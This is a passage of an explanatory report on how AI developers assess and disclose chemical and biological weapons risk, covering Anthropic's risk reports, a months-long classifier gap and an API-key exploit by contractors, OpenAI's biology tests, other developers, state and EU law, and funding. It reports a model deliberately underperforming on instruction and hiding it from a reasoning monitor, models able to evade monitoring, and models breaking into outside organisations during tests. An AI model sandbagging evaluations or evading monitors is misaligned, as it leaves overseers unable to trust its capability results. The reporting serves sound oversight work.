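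- A novice would need a model's help over weeks or months, so a brief failure of the safeguards would not be enough.
- Anthropic would find and fix any widely available jailbreak before an attacker had used it for that long.
- The checks on users with exemptions would keep out nearly all attackers.
- Someone able to steal the model's weights would probably not be the kind of attacker this section is about.

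Anthropic discussed most of these assumptions openly and admitted doubts about some. Besides the disagreement over tacit knowledge, it gave two reasons why test results are a poor guide to real danger: it doesn't know how skilled attackers are, and the tests use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating also relied on an assumption Anthropic did not list, that it knew every way people could access its models.

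Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons, a threat it called "inherently uncertain", as "low" because of the model's limitations, not its safeguards. It thought Opus 4.6 could neither help well-resourced attackers nor give novices enough assistance, and it mentioned classifiers only as a possibility for later. Within six months there was both a classifier failure, which would do more to undermine the rating for known weapons, and a jump in ability, which would do more to undermine the rating for novel ones.

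Neither rating corresponded to a defined probability. thezvi objects that without strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", the final choice between them depends on a general impression. Anthropic also redacted an entire appendix of the February report, including its title. The appendix is between an explanation of the two levels of protection and a description of how the company protects its weights, but a reader cannot tell whether it concerns weapons.

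### Eleven months without classifiers

The second report is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the earliest the policy allows. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day allowance only a week before the coverage date. As a result, the report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July.

The report's most important disclosure about weapons concerns Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers for use in training. According to The Next Web, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. By comparison, the largest group of exemptions Anthropic had disclosed in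 February covered up to 10,000 people at one life-sciences company.

The cause was a marker that Anthropic had intended for internal traffic. Attaching it to a conversation turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic reached none of the company's review systems. The classifiers and the people who follow up on blocked requests are supposed to be separate layers of protection, but this single setting disabled both. Anthropic could find misuse later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

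Anthropic left the vetting of these contractors to the outside firms that hired them. Many of those firms, Anthropic writes, "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the least sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate answers from a fixed set. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have found work at one of these firms, and that a red-teaming job would have given them the access they needed.

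Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check for harmful biological content in every message that people sent through the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, as The Next Web reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
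| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, only a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and a contractor had no obvious way to know that the classifiers were off. But the review was weakest on red-teaming work, which Anthropic's own footnote suggests an attacker would have chosen. A red teamer's job is to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would be hard to tell from an honest one, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If five transcripts had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times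 in three. The search also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous requests that look like ordinary science, and the difficulty of recognising them is what makes the classifiers unreliable.

Anthropic now thinks it more likely that its safeguards have other unknown gaps of this kind. It acknowledged that in February it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It therefore retrospectively raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It had found no harm, but it raised the rating because it had learned that its safeguards could fail for months without anyone noticing.

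### The contractors with an API key

A second failure involved some of the same platforms. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic alerted the company, which confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. The contractors then used models for purposes outside their assigned work.

This route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic thought this model had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold, so the classifiers mattered more for it than for most of the models on the feedback platforms. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or broke into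 the company's core networks.

The incident involved far fewer people than the gap in the classifiers, and Anthropic could check the records of what they had done. thezvi accepts the company's view that the risk was low and doubts that the contractors were working on biological weapons. He would worry more about someone using the access to copy the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic's need for a tip from outside is less reassuring, because its own monitoring had not caught the contractors in several weeks.

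Nobody had to defeat a classifier in either case. Anthropic's bug bounty and its searches for jailbreaks test how well the classifiers perform where they are running, so they would not have revealed that the classifiers were not running on some routes. thezvi writes that if someone now told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them without a jailbreak. He also noticed that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other methods. The institute's direct access to the classifiers' scores may be part of the reason.

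### The August ratings

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for readers interested in cybersecurity, lists known weapons as one of two categories whose ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low". The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", again with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's rating for novel weapons stayed the same between February and August, although the original reason for it no longer applied. In February, Anthropic had based the rating on its judgement that its best model could not yet help well-resourced attackers. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic accepted that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, but maintained that they did not meet the CB-2 threshold, which it had reworded in May.

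The "low" rating had better support by August than it did in February. By then, Anthropic was blocking almost all biology on Fable 5 or had just begun to relax that block, so safeguards now provided some of the protection that the models' limitations had provided before. Anthropic also argued that a catastrophe would require several unlikely events in a row. thezvi thinks "low" is reasonable for now, mainly because so few people want to carry out such an attack and those who do face many obstacles. But he complains that the company changed its standards after tests of Mythos 5 that seemed to him to show a good deal of uplift. The unchanged rating can obscure how much more Anthropic now depends on its classifiers and on the rarity of capable attackers.

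Little of this reached the wider public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, and with the higher risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic was not slowing AI development more broadly. It concluded that its work still passes a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull.

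### What outside reviewers have checked

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined another section of the February report, on automated research. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. METR found that one person had not answered a question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". It also considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the wording flawed, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could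 greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the published evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also took into account material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both an original and an updated review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the section in response. Anthropic's own staff had missed a small mistake, a miscounted survey answer, even though they had the raw survey.

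METR did not review the weapons sections. The SecureBio review that MCNAIR cited as an example presumably covered the biological part of a risk report, given the group's expertise. But SecureBio had already written tests for Anthropic and advised it on the threats described in the February report, so it was partly reviewing work it had helped to shape. When the August report came out, the trustees had not used their power to demand an outside review of it. thezvi favours using that power for the next report at the latest.

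For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether a draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model's answer, which Anthropic published, described the section under review as candid and largely faithful but listed three faults. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was important for understanding how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Such a review may be an inexpensive way to catch omissions, but Anthropic trained the reviewer, and the faults did not concern weapons.

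A more independent review of the weapons sections would be valuable, especially for the judgement that the models fall short of CB-2, but it probably would not have found the missing classifiers. Reviewers like METR check whether a company's conclusions follow from what it knows, and in February Anthropic did not know that the classifiers were off. Someone would have had to send test questions through every route to the models, including the contractors' platforms, to see whether anything blocked them. Anthropic has since agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, and they could run this test if it gives them access to the systems as well as documents about them.

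### Candour about known problems

For its first nine months, the contractors' gap fell under Anthropic's old policy, which included the promise to pause that the risk reports later replaced. Since October 2024, that policy had let Anthropic use lighter safeguards for testing and for sufficiently trusted users, as long as it combined access controls with monitoring. The feedback platforms had weak vetting and no monitoring, so Anthropic seems to have fallen short of its own standard while the promise was still in force. The promise made no difference because nobody knew there was a reason to pause. The new policy required Anthropic to report the lapse, and the public learned about it.

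thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports and changed his mind after reading the second one. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in it, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He overstates how voluntary this was, since the policy required Anthropic to report noteworthy lapses. But Anthropic wrote the policy, decides what is noteworthy, and could have described the gap in a single vague sentence. Instead it published the number of people, the cause, the poor vetting and the correction to its earlier rating.

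When Anthropic published the first report, with its rating of "very low but not negligible", the classifiers had already been off for about nine months on platforms open to tens of thousands of people, and they stayed off for about two months more. Readers could not have discovered this by questioning the report's assumptions, however carefully they did so. A company can only report the problems it has found, so its rating may be wrong even if every statement in the report is sincere.

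The correction was also slow. Anthropic turned the classifiers on in April but did not tell the public until 14 August. Its policy requires extra updates between reports for certain new models, but not for a failed safeguard, so it could wait for the next regular report. In the meantime, it released new models and left the public with a February rating that it had reason to doubt. A rule requiring public correction of serious failures within 30 days, the limit that already applies to its analysis of some internal models, would have brought the disclosure forward by more than two months.

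Outsiders also cannot tell how complete the list of failures is. thezvi thinks the report is mildly good news if it contains most of the serious incidents, and bad news if it contains only a few of many. Members of Congress have had the same problem with a different set of incidents, in which Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could now confirm that there were only three. The letter also asked which models and what period the test runs covered.

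Disclosure can also bring a company bad publicity. Anthropic's risk report led to a headline about 133 million unfiltered conversations, which a competitor with the same fault would have avoided by not publishing a report. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for similar gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

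Anthropic's timetable requires a third risk report by 14 February 2027, six months after the second. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes individual cases of misuse but does not rate the overall risk or assess whether the safeguards are working, so it is not a substitute for a risk report.

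## What other developers disclose and what the law requires

Anthropic's competitors disclose most of their work against weapons misuse in the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI includes enough figures for readers to check part of its reasoning, while some other developers give little more than a conclusion. Laws in the United States and Europe now set minimum disclosure requirements but leave companies considerable choice over what they make public.

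### OpenAI's High rating

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, it rated the model High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, cited this precaution as good practice in *Risky Business*. NTI also praised the detail in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the extensive red teaming by outside testers. SecureBio was one of those testers, according to MIT's AI Agent Index.

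The post *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* was less favourable. It criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls its policy requires at High, and added that any claim to have done so would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". NTI and the post could both be right, because a company can be open about what a model can do and vague about how well it protects the weights.

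The High rating has since become routine. OpenAI gave it to the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5* system card, and to all three models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including the low-cost ones. The rating therefore no longer distinguishes OpenAI's strongest models from its cheaper ones, and the most important decision about a new flagship is whether it has reached Critical.

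It is also unclear how much help a model must give to count as High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's tests don't resolve this, because they compare the model with experts rather than measuring what novices achieve with it.

### The biology tests on GPT-6 Astra

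OpenAI published its fullest recent account of these tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. It used four tests for the High threshold and took the pass mark for each from the performance of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
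| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because safety training can hide what a model knows. On the third test, this moves Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it. The adjustment would be hard to judge without results from GPT-Rosalind-6, which uses the same weights but refuses less often. Infobae reports that Rosalind scored 78.3% on the same test, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct.

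These percentages imply that Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, while Rosalind refused four and got 47 of the other 56 right. If the two models otherwise gave the same answers, Rosalind was right on about nine of the twelve extra questions it attempted. Counting every refusal as correct is therefore too generous, but it doesn't change the result, because each model was right on about 85% of the questions it attempted, which is above the threshold.

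The tests may no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI thinks the third and fourth may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Anthropic already considers SecureBio's virology test saturated, and Astra scored below the threshold on the remaining test. All the tests concerned biology, which OpenAI also uses as its indicator for chemistry.

OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical threshold, three of them new. They rely on unpublished laboratory results, which Astra could not have memorised, and require it to predict, for example, how changes to a protein affect its function. Where OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse the subject, it tested versions without refusal training. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. It came closest on a test about the viral shells used to deliver gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,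 scored almost the same. On a test of how viruses enter cells, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary. It set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that it was difficult to choose a number for three of the tests. In preparing for Critical, OpenAI and its advisers identified five bottlenecks for an expert attacker: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. All four tests measure design, so the published scores are good evidence that Astra is a mediocre biological designer but little evidence about the other four bottlenecks.

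SecureBio's separate tests had more mixed results. Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol or lower on questions of biological knowledge, except on the virology test, where it set a record. It did better on long tasks. A version without biological refusals reproduced published biological AI models at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. It also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on a test of evading screening, though SecureBio's experts questioned how practical the answer was. A model that can do long research tasks by itself might help an expert even if it makes poor predictions about proteins.

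All these results assume that the model did not deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra did this only when told to, and OpenAI does not claim that it underperformed in the weapons tests. But the company concedes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably, which matters most when a model scores just below a threshold.

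### OpenAI's safeguards and what it leaves out

OpenAI protects Astra much as Anthropic protects its models. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then runs a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology or chemistry and a slower one that checks the answers and can block them. It can restrict or ban accounts that keep asking for dangerous help. Like Anthropic, it is more concerned about sustained help than about a single dangerous answer getting through.

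In one test, OpenAI used prompts it had designed to break earlier models. Astra resisted 98.2% of those on the most severe biological subjects, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 10.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models the prompts were designed to break, so this comparison makes Astra look better than it should. The cheaper models in Astra's own family are a more useful comparison. GPT-6 Sol resisted 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna 73.0%, and OpenAI rates both as High. The test left out the classifiers, so these figures don't measure a real attacker's chances, but they show that the cheaper models depend more on the classifiers to prevent misuse.

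SecureBio tested the safeguards too. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, found no jailbreak that met its criteria for a serious one.

OpenAI does not publish the three attack scenarios it uses to test its High safeguards, because it thinks they could help an attacker. It has shown them to a few trusted outsiders. It is preparing four more for the Critical level and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders as part of that work. It also has not published a fuller internal report on the safeguards, which its leaders used when they approved the launch.

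### Why released weights change what safeguards can do

Most of these protections depend on the model running on the developer's computers. Once a company releases a model's weights, users can run it without the classifiers or an account that the company could ban. They can also train away the refusals, and the company cannot take the model back if it later finds a problem. The only remaining protections are those built into the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data, and further training may undo even these.

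OpenAI faced this problem when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Testing the ordinary models would have shown little about what a determined user could turn them into, so OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes the results. These versions were generally very good at long written answers and questions of tacit knowledge, but fell far short of human experts on some other tasks. They did worse overall than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and added only slightly to the biological abilities of the open models already available.

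This is a much better test for an open model than checking whether it refuses, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers could use only the training methods and software of 2025, while anyone who downloaded the weights can keep applying better ones for years. The test also compares the model with other open models, and that baseline rises with each release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and developers in China

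The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one critical capability level for all four CBRN classes. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. The company also sets a lower "alert threshold" to warn it that a model is getting close. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge to reach the alert threshold. Three months later it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability level, because the model's answers were generally not complete or detailed enough to help such attackers significantly. The alert threshold is useful because it gives a company something definite to announce before it makes the harder decision about whether a model has reached the capability level.

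Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers chemical and biological weapons and starts from the outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Meta keeps a model internal if it would significantly help someone towards one of these outcomes, and stops development if the model would make the outcome possible by itself. This approach suits a company that had been releasing its models' weights, because it can't enforce restrictions on a model after release. But when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it described its tests for weapons risks in a few sentences and gave no scores.

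The risk management framework that xAI adopted in August 2025 sets a different kind of limit. Its main criterion for biological and chemical misuse is that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A company can measure this easily and often. However, it tests the safeguards rather than the model's abilities, so a weak model and a far more dangerous one would get the same result if they refused equally often. xAI published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model.

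Chinese developers also differ in what they publish. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. After testing a range of Chinese and Western models, the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. DeepSeek, which is much better known abroad and releases its models' weights, had published no policy with a weapons threshold by the end of 2025.

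| Developer | Chemical or biological threshold | Has a model reached it? | Tests published | Lapses in weapons safeguards reported | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not (Sept 2026) | Many designs, some scores | Yes (Aug 2026) | None on weapons for Mythos 5.1 (Sept 2026) |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | High treated as reached, Critical not (Sept 2026) | Designs, scores and thresholds | None comparable (Aug 2026) | SecureBio (Sept 2026) |
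| Google DeepMind | One level for all CBRN (Sept 2025) | Alert only (Aug 2025); level not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | Mostly summaries | None comparable (Aug 2026) | Early access for the UK AI Security Institute (Nov 2025) |
| Meta | High and critical (Feb 2025) | Not announced for Llama 4 (Apr 2025) | Outline without scores | None comparable (Aug 2026) | None named for Llama 4 |
| xAI | Limit on answers to restricted requests (Aug 2025) | Not applicable, as it does not measure ability | Scores for Grok 4 (Aug 2025) | None comparable (Aug 2026) | None named for Grok 4 |
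| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yellow and red lines (July 2025) | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Designs and scores | None comparable (Aug 2026) | Framework written with Concordia AI |
| DeepSeek | None by end of 2025 | Not applicable | General safety tests | None comparable (Aug 2026) | US government tests, not focused on weapons (Sept 2025) |

The column on lapses draws on The Next Web's observation in August that no rival had matched Anthropic's disclosures about its own safeguards. Of the columns, it makes the industry look worst, but it may be unfair to some companies, because a developer that has never applied a classifier to biology cannot report that one failed.

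### What government testers do

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the developers. Anthropic lists both among the organisations that have tested its models. The UK institute's work on biological safeguards is better documented. From May 2025 it tested the biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with access to unreleased prototypes, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, and versions of the models that do not refuse requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities.

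The institute's published assessment in Astra's system card examined whether the model could avoid being monitored. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it do so, but the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra on long tasks. This relates to weapons only indirectly, because avoiding monitoring could affect how reliable the capability tests are. SecureBio, a private body, provided the card's outside assessment of biology.

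The American centre tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and reported that, with a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the comparison American models. These figures cover malicious requests in general, and the centre, as a US government body, had an interest in the comparison. It did not need DeepSeek's permission to run the tests because anyone can download the models. For closed models, government testers depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for permission to publish, and they cannot stop a release.

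### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train very large models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model could, for example, cause such an incident by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

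The California definition covers all four classes, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both narrowed their own policies to two. To comply with SB 53 and other rules, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 that covers all four, and it kept its narrower Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Because of the law, radiological and nuclear threats are again covered in a published document, but the law does not specify how thoroughly a company must test for them.

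With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the results, and state how far, if at all, it used outside evaluators. It may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Act prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million, unless the company made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

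The law's rules on reporting incidents are fairly narrow. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to warn the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. For weapons, such an incident essentially means that a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, or that someone has stolen the model's weights and people have died or been hurt. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractor platforms would apparently not have qualified, because nobody found any harm. Only the company's own policy required it to tell the public. A competitor with the same fault and no such policy could probably stay silent, and would have less reason to look for the fault.

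New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and closely follows the California text, with similar duties to publish a framework and similar grounds for redaction. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and assigns oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office will have its own staff and may ask better questions than California's emergency office, which mainly receives reports.

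Neither law requires developers to let outsiders check their conclusions about weapons. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028. The audits' value for CBRN will depend on whether the audit teams include people who understand biology and chemistry, as well as people who can confirm that a company followed its own procedures.

### The European code of practice

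The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

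Signatories must always assess CBRN risk. The code's definition includes making it significantly easier for someone to obtain or use such weapons and making the weapons significantly more harmful, so it covers both novice and expert attackers. Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a report with its risk assessment, test results and safeguards. It must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for CBRN risk because few organisations have the expertise to evaluate it.

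European regulators will therefore see more than American readers do, but the European public may not, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Whether detail helps attackers

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. OpenAI's attack scenarios combine a pathogen, a type of attacker and the obstacles that attacker would face, which is close to an attack plan. Publishing test questions would also spoil the tests for later models. A table of scores could help an attacker a little. OpenAI's results show that GPT-6 Luna is easier to jailbreak than Astra, though an attacker could discover this in an afternoon by trying both.

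Secrecy also hides weak evidence, and publication has exposed it in several cases. For example, Ho and Berg could spot the impossible upper limit in Anthropic's planning trial only because the company had published the control group's score.

OpenAI has also published faults in its own tests. In one test, since retired, the model had to find the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that there was only one, but some early versions worked this out from the name of a variable in the software. Astra still scored 0.0%, although picking one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time. OpenAI counted this as below the Critical threshold. The score may reflect how Astra understood the task more than its ability in biology, and outsiders could not have raised this possibility without the test's description and the score. Infobae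 reports that on 30 October OpenAI also lowered one of SecureBio's scores for Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra, unlike the models it was compared with, had been able to search the web.

None of these details would help someone make a weapon. The dangerous information is in the questions, the model's answers and the scenarios, but a reader judging whether the evidence is sound mostly needs to know how many people took part, how the graders scored them, what score would have changed the decision, and how uncertain the result is. OpenAI publishes most of this for its four High tests, including the number of experts behind three of the thresholds, and has not suggested that doing so was a mistake. That makes it hard for other developers to justify withholding it on security grounds. Commercial reasons for withholding it, such as not wanting to show how few experts a company consulted,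 deserve less sympathy.

Developers can show genuinely dangerous material to a few qualified outsiders instead of publishing it, as OpenAI did with its scenarios and as developers do with the AI Office under the European code. This works only if the outsiders can disagree publicly. OpenAI has not named the outsiders who saw its scenarios or published their views.

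## Grants, credits and investments for outside groups

Developers now provide some of the money that outside groups need to check developers' claims or build defences against misuse of their models. Headline figures often combine types of support that cost the company very different amounts.

A cash grant costs the AI company its full value, and the recipient can spend it on salaries, travel or legal advice. Model credits let the recipient use the company's models for free up to a stated value, calculated at the company's own prices. The company pays for the computing needed to answer the requests, which presumably costs less than the listed price, and unused credits cost it nothing. With an equity investment, the company buys part of a business and may make a profit, while the business gets cash. Under a contract, such as Anthropic's with Deloitte, the company pays for work it needs.

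Credits can't pay a virologist's salary, but they are worth as much as cash to a group that would have bought the same amount of model use anyway. They can be worth more than their face value if they come with access to a model that is not on general sale, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind.

### OpenAI's award to the Nuclear Threat Initiative

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper on how governments should respond to advanced AI and invited outside groups to test and challenge its ideas. More than 400 people and organisations applied. On 17 August, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company announced the 14 projects it would fund. Nine are about widening economic opportunity, in areas such as tax, energy and hospital records, and five are about making society more resilient.

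Only one of the 14, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), deals with biological threats. Two others concern severe risks from AI more generally. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, will study how to train national-security staff in AI safety, and the Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control.

NTI will first examine whether organisations in different countries can legally and securely share information about AI models' biological abilities, the risks and ways to reduce them. It will then design a basic system for sharing it. Hayley Severance, who helps to run NTI's biological programmes, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* that developers and biosecurity experts need to know what they are allowed to discuss, because rules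 differ between jurisdictions. She added that the problem also exists between laboratories.

Such a system could help when a platform sends refused requests to other companies' models, as happened in one of Anthropic's September cases. Anthropic warned those companies, but a developer unsure what it may legally share might hesitate or leave out important details. An agreed channel would also help a developer without its own specialists recognise a warning.

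The grant covers a legal feasibility study and a basic design for an international information-sharing system, according to OpenAI. All the projects last only six months, with results due in 2027. Somebody else would have to pay to build and run the system, although Scientific American introduced its story by saying that the grant would fund the system itself.

OpenAI is giving the 14 projects a combined $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits, but neither OpenAI nor NTI has disclosed NTI's share. Scientific American reported that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, or up to $14 million in total. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Chalfant (2026), who had the details before the announcement, also gives $1 million as the total for all 14 in *OpenAI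 funds new think tank projects*.

Severance said NTI would use its credits to tag information, which would let it analyse more material in greater depth. This should be uncontroversial as long as the material is public. OpenAI's competitors might object to an OpenAI model reading their confidential findings if a later version of the system held any.

OpenAI published the awards under "Global Affairs", and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke for the programme. He told Chalfant that the recipients could serve as "laboratories of democracy". A company that wants to influence policy benefits when think tanks from across the political spectrum work on its proposals. This doesn't make NTI's project less useful, but the $1 million is for policy research, and only a small part of it goes to biosecurity.

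### What philanthropies give the same groups

NTI has received much larger sums from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* describes a grant of $6 million over three years, awarded in October 2017, and lists three later ones. The largest, in 2023, was $7.83 million over three years, or about $218,000 a month. At that rate, OpenAI's average cash award would cover about ten days, and the whole $1 million, even if NTI had received all of it, would cover less than five months.

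Some groups that AI developers support also receive grants from Open Philanthropy. It lists a $6.53 million grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, about 90 times OpenAI's average award, and three grants to SecureBio totalling $8 million.

A six-month project costs less than a programme that lasts for years, but the two kinds of grant also pay for different things. NTI planned to spend about $2.1 million of the 2017 grant on staff, $2.65 million on the direct costs of projects and $750,000 on ideas that might come up later, with the rest going to overheads. Credits could have replaced only part of the project costs. Open Philanthropy thought at the time that NTI would probably find other donors for particular projects but not for the general running of its biosecurity programme. OpenAI's award fits that expectation because it was for a particular project.

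Open Philanthropy also disclosed more about its decision than OpenAI did. It published the amount, a budget outline, its reasons, and its main doubt, which was whether NTI could hire fast enough to carry out its plans. OpenAI published a short description of each project without the amount.

### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have given outside biosecurity researchers larger grants through the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 and has received more than $10 million. The money came from the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals have shared more than $5 million. The average grant is about $455,000, over six times the average cash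 award in OpenAI's August programme.

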